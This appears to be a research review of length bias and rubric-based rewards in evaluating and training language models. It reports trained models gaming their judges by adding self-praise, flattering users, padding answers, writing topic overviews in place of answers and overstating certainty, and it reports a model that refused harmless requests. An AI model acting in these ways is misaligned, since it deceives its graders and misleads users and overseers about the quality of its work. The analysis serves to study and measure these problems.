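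These adjusted scores are less certain than OpenAI's own. OpenAI found the slopes by varying the verbosity of its own models, and Claude may add a different amount of useful material when it writes at length. NAVER's judge was GPT-5 mini, which is in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. A self-preference like the one Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5 could explain a lead of 1.3.

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to length. The tracking site LLM Reference lists OpenAI's June 2026 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard as 31.1 before length adjustment and 33.1 after, with answers averaging 1,751 characters. NAVER's unadjusted score for the same model is 7.5 points higher, although the answers were about as long, so the judge or the test settings must explain the difference. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation.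 Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system gained about 6 points on HealthBench Professional when it received whole conversations instead of only the last message. Adjusting for length makes two scores comparable only if the tests were otherwise the same.

### Why length hardly matters on HealthBench Consensus

On HealthBench Consensus, 500 extra characters add 0.20 points, about a twentieth of what they add on HealthBench Hard. This version of the benchmark keeps only criteria based on 34 behaviours that Arora and colleagues considered especially important, and only where at least two physicians had confirmed that the criterion suited the conversation. Longer answers therefore have few extra points to gain. For example, telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance earns credit only once, and the rubric doesn't reward a list of less important facts.

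There is a simpler explanation, which is that models already score about 95 on Consensus and have almost nothing left to gain. A fairer comparison divides each slope by the points still missing. Using the average unadjusted scores of the four Instant models in OpenAI's system card, 500 extra characters are worth the following share of the missing points:

- HealthBench: 2.99 of 49.7, or 6.0%
- HealthBench Hard: 3.92 of 78.6, or 5.0%
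- HealthBench Consensus: 0.20 of 5.2, or 3.9%
- HealthBench Professional: 1.47 of 61.7, or 2.4%

By this measure, Consensus is not unusual. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI may have fitted the slopes to other models and because some of the missing points are penalties, which a model can't recover by writing more. Still, it suggests that the slope is small mostly because scores are close to the ceiling, and that the type of criterion matters little. A model that failed many of the consensus criteria might therefore gain a lot by writing more. That would be hard to check with existing models, since even GPT-4o, which scored 0.0 on Hard, scored 88.7 on Consensus.

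HealthBench Professional has the lowest share, perhaps because its answers were already the longest, at 2,300 to 3,000 characters, so further text added less.

### Whether the penalty is fair

OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better when the added information is valuable. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company TietAI sells the system they tested, object that the penalty treats short texts as better in themselves. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47 on HealthBench Professional, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 71. Different questions call for answers of different lengths, so these averages do not show how lengthening a given answer would change its score. But if the pattern is roughly right, the benefit of length is large at first and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent.

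They also told their system to cut wordiness but keep doses, warning signs and other clinical content, which shortened the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 67.7 to 65.9, although a footnote gives the Gemini scores in the opposite order. The paper attributes the rise under GPT-5.4 to a smaller length penalty. If so, the smaller penalty should have added 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the score before the penalty must have fallen by about 3.6 points. Either the answers lost useful content despite the instruction, or the judge had been giving credit for wordiness, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The loss itself is uncertain, because each score has a sampling error of about 2 points.

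The formula has a more basic problem with very short and very long answers. A blank response would earn roughly nothing from the rubric, but the formula would add 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard because the response is 2,000 characters below the reference length. NAVER trained one version of its model with a reward for every criterion it met. That version scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment and 3.8 after it, which implies answers of about 8,700 characters. Its adjusted score is therefore lower than a blank response would get. Answers that long may well be tiresome, but patients would still prefer them to no answer at all.

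So the objection is right that the formula doesn't work as a general measure of quality. The adjusted score makes more sense as an estimate of what a model would have scored if its answers had averaged 2,000 characters. This estimate is plausible for OpenAI's Instant models on HealthBench, whose answers average within about 300 characters of that length, and the adjustment changes their scores by less than 2 points. The estimate is doubtful for a model that writes twice as much. Developers could measure the effect directly by running every model at several verbosity settings and comparing scores at equal lengths.

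Even a perfect estimate would leave the criteria and the verdicts as they were. Take the nosebleed rubric from the beginning of this report, scored by HealthBench's formula and slope:

| Answer | Assumed length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 300 characters | 80 | 90 |
| Longer answer, mentions blood thinners | 380 characters | 100 | 110 |
| Longer answer, padding, advice to blow the nose hard | 1,180 characters | 100 | 105 |

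(A single answer can exceed 100 because only the mean is clipped.) The padded answer now scores below the clean one, which is an improvement, but it still beats the short answer even though its advice could restart the bleeding. The penalty discourages text that meets no criterion, but an 80-character remark that meets one loses half a point and earns 20. A model would still gain by briefly covering everything a rubric might list.

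### Earlier corrections for pairwise comparisons

Others had corrected scores after grading before OpenAI did. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose.

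They then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The formula's length term levels off when the difference is large, which limits the penalty for very long answers, whereas under OpenAI's straight line the penalty keeps growing with length.

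As evidence that the correction worked, Dubois and colleagues reported that AlpacaEval's ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is useful evidence that the judge favoured length more than people did, but people may favour it too. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang examined the website's votes in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added style to the formula that comparative judgement uses for essays:

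P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B + βd))

Here v is the value of each model, d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and β is the influence of length on the voters. The formula also had separate terms for headings, lists and bold type. With all the features on a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. After the formula accounted for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

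All three corrections estimate how scores or votes change with length, but none can show how much of that change reflects better answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may be better in substance, in which case β includes some real quality. OpenAI's method has the advantage of varying verbosity deliberately, while theirs relies on the length differences already present in the answers people voted on. The Arena's correction has the advantage of using human votes.

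### A rubric benchmark with little link to length

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that length hardly affects scores on its benchmark, even though the scores are not corrected for length. The benchmark tests how well models describe 1,038 images, using 10,718 criteria. Some criteria cover essential facts, and a description that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share it meets of the remaining criteria, which cover details that models often miss or get wrong. The correlation between description length and score was −0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.172 for Kimi K2.6, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards precision rather than wordiness.

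Their figures are compatible with a length effect as large as HealthBench's. If scores for individual HealthBench answers typically vary by 30 points around the average and their lengths by 700 characters, OpenAI's slope of 2.99 points per 500 characters would produce a correlation of only 0.14, less than Kimi's. Most of the variation between answers comes from other things, such as the difficulty of the question, and averages out when a benchmark compares whole models. A consistent advantage for longer answers remains, so an effect barely visible among individual answers can determine which model ranks first.

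Differences between the images could also hide an effect. A crowded screenshot needs a longer description than a photograph of a dog and is harder to describe correctly, so long descriptions may score poorly because of the images. The scoring rule also gives no obvious reason to expect a smaller length effect. The essential facts are mostly things a description must include, and giving a zero for missing one penalizes omissions more heavily than HealthBench does. On the other hand, a longer description offers more chances to misread a number or invent an object, and the criteria for common mistakes may catch these errors better than medical rubrics catch bad advice. Wei and colleagues tested 25 models on the benchmark but report these correlations for only two. Having each model describe the same images at several lengths, as OpenAI did with health questions, would show whether length affects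 the rubric scores.

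## Reports from models trained on rubric scores

Developers can correct a benchmark score for length after a model has answered, but a score used in training changes the model itself and reinforces any behavior that raises the score. Developers who train on rubric scores have described several such behaviors and the criteria they added to suppress them.

### From general principles to specific rules

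Rubric rewards grew out of attempts to replace some human ratings with written standards. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose which of two answers better followed a principle, such as being less harmful. They used these choices to train a reward model to predict which answers a grader would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. The same principles applied to every question, so the judge model had considerable freedom to decide what counted as harmful. When they trained for too long, the trained model became overly harsh or added stock phrases of comfort to most of its replies to hostile prompts. They reworded some principles to discourage harshness.

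Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced broad principles with narrow statements. They worked at OpenAI and wanted a chatbot that would refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely but answer harmless ones. DeepMind had asked people whether Sparrow broke specific rules, whereas Mu and colleagues gave this job to a judge model. They wrote yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". For each statement, the judge estimates the probability φ that it is true. Then:

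total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here R is the score from a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness, and each w is a weight.

Software chose the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers whose correct order followed from the rules, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The software looked for weights that minimised the average, over pairs of these answers, of

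max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

This is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to a refusal that scolds the user and 2.5 to a polite one. A weight of −2 on judgmental language lowers the scolding refusal to 1, so the polite one leads by 1.5.

To test the result, members of the team graded answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

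| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules clearly led to fewer needless refusals than training on human safety ratings, but slightly more unsafe content. Its advantage over training on helpfulness alone is less certain. On a measure that combines the two columns, training with the rules scored 97.1 and training on helpfulness alone scored 95.8, each with a standard error of nearly 1 point.

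At first, the model trained on human safety ratings was even more cautious. It refused every harmless request in the test because the data contained too few examples of such refusals with low ratings. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison. Rules avoid this problem because the judge penalises a needless refusal whenever the model writes one, but they depend on the judge's accuracy. The largest judge was right about 94% of the statements in a set the researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest about 44%. Models trained with smaller judges refused more harmless requests, so the judges' errors carried over into the models' behaviour.

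Mu and colleagues point out that their method suits behaviour that is easy to describe and check, and that rules for a good essay would be much harder to write.

### A separate rubric for each question

Shan and Shao distinguish general principles about what matters, set before anyone has seen the question, from criteria that depend on the question. Gunjal and colleagues used the second approach. GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, either gave a verdict on each criterion or read the whole rubric and returned a single score. When it gave separate verdicts, software added up the weights of the criteria met, which were 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall.

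The single-score method did best. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then tested the model on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no grading | 20.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
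| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

Compared with a plain rating, a reference answer added 7.8 points and a rubric added 8.1. A rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0, less than the two separate gains combined, so reference answers and rubrics evidently supply much of the same information.

These scores don't show whether the rubric made the model better or only more thorough. OpenAI's estimate for its own models implies that about 700 extra characters would raise a HealthBench score by 4.2 points, as much as the best rubric added to a reference answer. Writing more is less likely to help on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On that test, a model trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings. This suggests some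 real learning, but the gain is much smaller than the 31% that Gunjal and colleagues report for their main HealthBench comparison.

The pitfall criteria seem to have had little effect. A model trained without them scored 37.2, the same as one trained with them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write weak pitfall criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating another model's mistakes. If they are right, a rubric may contain absence criteria and still reward little except added content.

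*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) bases grading criteria on actual mistakes. For each of 130,000 requests from chatbot users, small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, read them and listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. A model trained with these checklists did better on two of three benchmarks than one trained with checklists written from the request alone, and equally well on the third.

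The same large model then scored two answers to each request from 0 to 100 on every checklist question. It did this 25 times, and software averaged the scores. If a program could check a question, such as whether the answer contains a certain word, the software averaged the program's result with the model's. It then weighted and combined each answer's scores, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. Training made the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

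Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a judge's checklist scores raised its results on three tests of following detailed instructions by 1.3, 3.9 and 6.0 points. When the same judge used nearly the same instructions but no checklist, training lowered the results by 1 to 2 points. This is a fairly clean comparison between a rubric and holistic grading, because the judge, the requests and the training method were the same.

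Viswanathan and colleagues also used two benchmarks that report win rates with and without a correction for style or length, so readers can check for the effects of style and length.

| Training signal | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
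| Judge with a checklist | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the checklist's lead over the same judge without one falls from 7.4 points to 3.7 after the correction, so longer answers probably explain about half of it. The checklist's gain over the starting model falls from 2.7 points to 0.9, which could be chance. The reward model's gain falls by more, from 11.3 points to 5.3, so checklist training seems to have lengthened answers somewhat, but less than training with the reward model did. On Arena-Hard, the checklist's gain over the starting model grows from 3.3 points to 5.6 after the correction, so formatting and length do not explain it.

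### Plans, flattery and self-praise

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the nosebleed question, this might be "A good answer covers first aid, warning signs and medicines", which mentions every topic in the rubric but doesn't help the user. They added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a suitable tone. The results above come from models trained with this criterion. Viswanathan and colleagues did not compare how often the overviews appeared with and without it.

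A model can influence a judge more directly by stating in its answer that the answer meets the requirements. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using model-written criteria and a judge model that checked answers against them. Early in training, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The first requires the response to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the second requires it to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end.

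This remedy was probably more effective because an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of equal weight, one of which forbids self-evaluation. If the reward is the share of criteria met, an answer that includes self-praise loses one-eighth of a point. Self-praise still raises the score if it leads the judge to credit, on average, more than one criterion that the answer fails. With an all-or-nothing reward, an answer gets 0 if the judge detects self-praise.

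The final model met every criterion for 58.1% of the prompts in a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, up from 51.4% before training. A version trained on the share of criteria met reached only 53.6%, but the benchmark counts only perfect answers, which favours the final model's stricter reward.

He and colleagues write that the two criteria fully solved the problem. They also trained a model without the criteria, but they illustrate the difference with a single example instead of counting how often the habit appeared. In the example, a user asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, with about half mentioning fruit or vegetables. The model trained without the criteria followed most of its jokes with a note on the requirements they met, revised one joke, and reprinted the set until the answer broke off. The model trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and stopped,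 but all five mentioned fruit or vegetables. Four did in the other model's answer, which was slightly closer to the half the user requested.

He and colleagues also trained their judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.52 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Their example is a party invitation in which the user allowed only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original judge counted its exclamation marks at the end and then rewrote the invitation again and again. The model trained with the improved judge wrote one tidy invitation with ten exclamation marks. In both examples the visible habit disappeared, but the answers still broke the user's instructions, and the violation was now less obvious.

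Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found similar habits in a model they trained for creative and conversational writing. According to Bessi (2025), in a commentary with the same title, the team used more than 10,000 rubrics but only 5,000 training examples, and the model gained 5.2 percentage points on humanities benchmarks. The researchers searched early training runs for answers with suspiciously high rewards. Some of these answers opened by complimenting the user or the question, and others praised themselves. Huang and colleagues wrote a rubric against both habits and used it in later stages of training, which they describe as more stable. That stability is only indirect evidence about flattery, since a model can learn to give subtler compliments that the rubric doesn't mention.

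### When a remedy encourages another habit

The Chinese company Moonshot also wrote rules against these habits. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 writes several answers and compares them in pairs using three kinds of rubric: core values for the assistant, rules intended to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks. It may weigh most of these rubrics against its own preferences. Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this will also improve its judgement on other tasks. For tasks with detailed instructions, a separate check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed them.

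The rules against reward hacking forbid opening compliments and explanations of why an answer is good, and they discourage disclaimers and hedging. In an appendix, the Kimi team acknowledge that their rubric may therefore favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. This is a plausible case of relocation. "This answer is accurate" and "I may be wrong about this" are both comments by the model on its own answer, but the second can help a reader decide whether to check the facts, so a rule that treats them alike removes useful information along with the self-praise.

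The Kimi team present this as a possible, unmeasured side effect. Researchers could easily measure it by giving the model questions with known answers before and after training, and checking whether its wording became more certain without its answers becoming more accurate. Such a change may matter because people in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted an explanation more when it began with "I am sure".

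Length requires a different remedy, because a developer can limit it without a judge. Moonshot sets a maximum length for each type of task, then cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds it. The company reports that this made answers more concise. Such a limit stops very long answers but doesn't discourage padding in answers under the limit.

But training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model using 402 prompts from He and colleagues' benchmark, with a fifth held out for testing. The average score on the test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens (words or parts of words) to 733. The final score is somewhat inflated because they used the same test prompts to choose the best version of the model, but the fall in length is too large to dismiss for that reason. These prompts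 often limit length or forbid certain content, so their criteria can reward a model for leaving things out, which medical rubrics seldom do. Length evidently depends more on the content of the criteria than on the use of a rubric.

Some researchers now revise the rubric during training. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews the results, keeps a fixed set of core criteria, and changes the others when it detects reward hacking. Its instructions include a sample lesson about a criterion for wit that encouraged sarcasm and needed tightening. This approach can respond quickly to a new habit, but only if the reviewing model flags it as a fault. The model might, for example, treat a gradual increase in confidence as an improvement.

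### What the developers' evidence can establish

To find out whether a criterion removed a habit, researchers need to compare two training runs that differ only in that criterion and count how often the habit appears in each. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the habit disappeared because of the criterion or because of a better judge, a different reward formula or a change in the training questions. They also need to look for other habits, since self-praise might fall while length or false certainty rises. He and colleagues came closest with their run without the two criteria, but they published examples, not counts.

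*OPD Before RL* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that could supply such a count. For every criterion, the judge answers two questions: whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the answer really meets it once the judge ignores attempts to win credit without substance. These attempts include addressing the grader, asserting that the answer is complete, and listing topics without discussing them, much like the habits the developers describe. The criteria with a yes to the first question and a no to the second show how much of a score comes from these habits. The judge must still credit genuine content elsewhere in the answer, so an answer that boasts also gets credit for correctly saying to pinch the nose. However, the judge can only find the kinds of gaming it has been told about, and it may be wrong.

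Developers also choose which side effects to report. Most of those described here are habits that a developer noticed and believed it had fixed. Self-praise is easy to notice because no user wants it, but someone reading individual answers is unlikely to notice that answers have become 10% longer or slightly more confident on average. If a report mentions no side effects, the model may have had none, or nobody may have looked. Mahmoud and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still no systematic study of reward hacking with rubrics, and cited He and colleagues' observation as one of the early signs.

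Developers often test a model with the same kind of judge that trained it. In Gunjal et al.'s experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores. If the judge wrongly credits vague answers, training will produce more of them, and the test will score them as improvements. He et al. used a different judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, for their final test, which guards against errors specific to the training judge but not against errors both judges make.

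Mu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can affect the measured improvement. They tested their models on 790 unsafe prompts from real users. Rule-based training raised the share of answers without unsafe content from 69% to 96% when measured by the judge that had supplied the rewards, and from 86% to 95% when measured by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The first improvement is almost three times as large as the second. Llama Guard may use a narrower definition of unsafe content, so the difference does not prove that the model had learned to write answers that its training judge in particular would score well. Blind human grading is better evidence, and it also showed a smaller improvement, from 93.6% to 97.3%, though on a different mix of prompts that included many harmless ones.

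## Training experiments checked by independent judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, tested whether gains from rubric training hold up under other judges. They trained models with one judge and had three stronger judges grade the results. They also compared grades given with and without the rubric, which separates errors in the verdicts from gaps in the rubric.

### The training runs and the panel

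The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each subject, they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one.

The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same instructions as the training judges but did not influence the training. The table compares the two training judges with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the judge marked as met and the panel did not.

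| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. On a measure where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is therefore more likely to be right when it disagrees with GPT-4o-mini. But it was no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, so the expert data give little reason to prefer either when those two disagree.

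### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Then:

undeserved share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 200 points and all three models on the panel reject criteria worth 78 of those points, the undeserved share is 39%. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low.

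| Subject | Weak judge, start → end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

The share did not trend upward under the strong judge. Under the weak judge, it also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical data, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

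A rising share can mean that real improvement has slowed, not that the judge is making more mistakes. If the judge newly credits only 100 points later in training and the panel rejects 65 of them, the share rises to 65% even though undeserved credit has fallen from 78 points to 65. The panel's own rubric scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. So training with the weak judge did help the model meet more criteria, but the last 200 steps raised only GPT-4o-mini's scores.

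Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a steeper decline. Several of them also work at Scale AI, and they used the same collection of rubrics and the same weak judge, so their evidence is not fully independent. They trained the newer Qwen3-8B and tested it on prompts from other benchmarks. On HealthBench Hard, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31% around step 240 and later averaged 28%. On ResearchQA, the score given by Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

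Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in Claude's grading could shift its whole curve up or down but could not make that curve fall while the other rises. This is true of a constant bias, but a bias against long answers would lower Claude's scores more as answers grew. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out errors that change with the model. This explanation seems unlikely on ResearchQA, because its criteria mostly require content, such as comparisons, examples and limitations. Padding cannot remove such content, so a fall of more than 20 points suggests that the answers lost some of it.

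### How judges come to credit too much

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each case of undeserved credit, then had a smaller model sort the 53,447 explanations. The nosebleed examples below illustrate the three kinds of error they found.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Tells the person to lean forward and pinch the nose | "Pinch your nose." |
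| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains that tilting the head back lets blood run down the throat | "Don't tilt your head back." |
| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | Says that blood thinners can prolong the bleeding | "Some medicines affect the blood." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training.

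If longer answers contain more of these near misses, training with the weak judge should lengthen answers more, and it did. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The prompts and rubrics were the same, so the extra growth must come from the judge's verdicts, unless it is chance variation between single runs. This is some of the best available evidence that judges can still favor longer answers when they grade each criterion separately.

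Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the verdicts by deleting text from 1,000 answers that a model had written during training, each of which had received credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer, one without the content the criterion required and one without some generic statements that did not help meet it.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
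|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content made answers lose credit only 11 percentage points more often than deleting filler did when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and 25 points more often when GPT-5.4-mini was. Some answers may never have contained the required content, so there would have been nothing relevant to delete. The figures describe answers that a judge had already credited during training, and therefore overstate how often these judges err on ordinary answers. But training reinforces these credited answers. Fan and Yoon also found that removing one undeserved credit could move an answer from above its group's average to below it, so that training would discourage the answer instead of encouraging it.

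In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this varied by region. A criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these two judges, the training reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

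The choice of judge affects results on other rubrics too. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five judges on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science data, and the final scores differed substantially (*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*).

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Checking every verdict with three leading models is expensive, and a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger one to use as a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the model being trained.

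They put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same model would find those answers with the rubric and without it. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the two can be compared token by token:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

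If the model typically gives a token a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric makes no difference, because the model already writes as if it had been given the criteria.

The method works because the model can meet most criteria when they are in its instructions. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training has to teach the model to anticipate the criteria, and the gap between its scores with and without the rubric measures its progress.

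Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero midway through training and then stalled or widened. The panel's scores peaked within 100 steps of that point, while GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at or near the end of training. In the medical runs with models of three sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have given scores at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best possible stopping point. Stopping at GPT-4o-mini's highest score would have given scores 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The improvement is small, but using the gap to decide when to stop requires no other judge.

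The signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can miss a decline in quality. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, which would have led a developer relying on this signal to continue. But according to judges who didn't see the rubric, the answers had become worse.

### Sound verdicts, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Among the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, there were 304 on which the panel preferred the original without the rubric but the trained model with it.

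The same three models judged both times, so a weak training judge cannot explain the reversal. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer's qualities from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
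| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three panel members, judging separately, rated the answers as more complete but lower in overall quality. Quality declined less with a stronger training judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

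On HealthBench, the reversal was much weaker. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the original on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's rubrics, which give absence criteria more weight. That could explain why judges using those rubrics favored the trained model less strongly. It cannot explain why judges without a rubric also favored the original less strongly, since HealthBench's criteria were not used in training. A likelier reason is that the trained model wrote shorter answers on HealthBench, averaging 3,444 characters.

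The model's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1 with the physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.212 to 0.308, or nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The extra 1,377 characters in its answers would account for about 8 of those points, by OpenAI's estimate for its own models. That estimate may not hold for a small Qwen model, but it suggests that the improvement is largely what longer answers usually gain on this benchmark.

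### What the judges without the rubric were told

The judges who preferred the original model had no question-specific criteria, but their general criteria favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. They scored factual correctness by counting mistakes, regardless of the answer's length, so an answer with one or two minor errors got a 5 and one with five or more false claims got a 1. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

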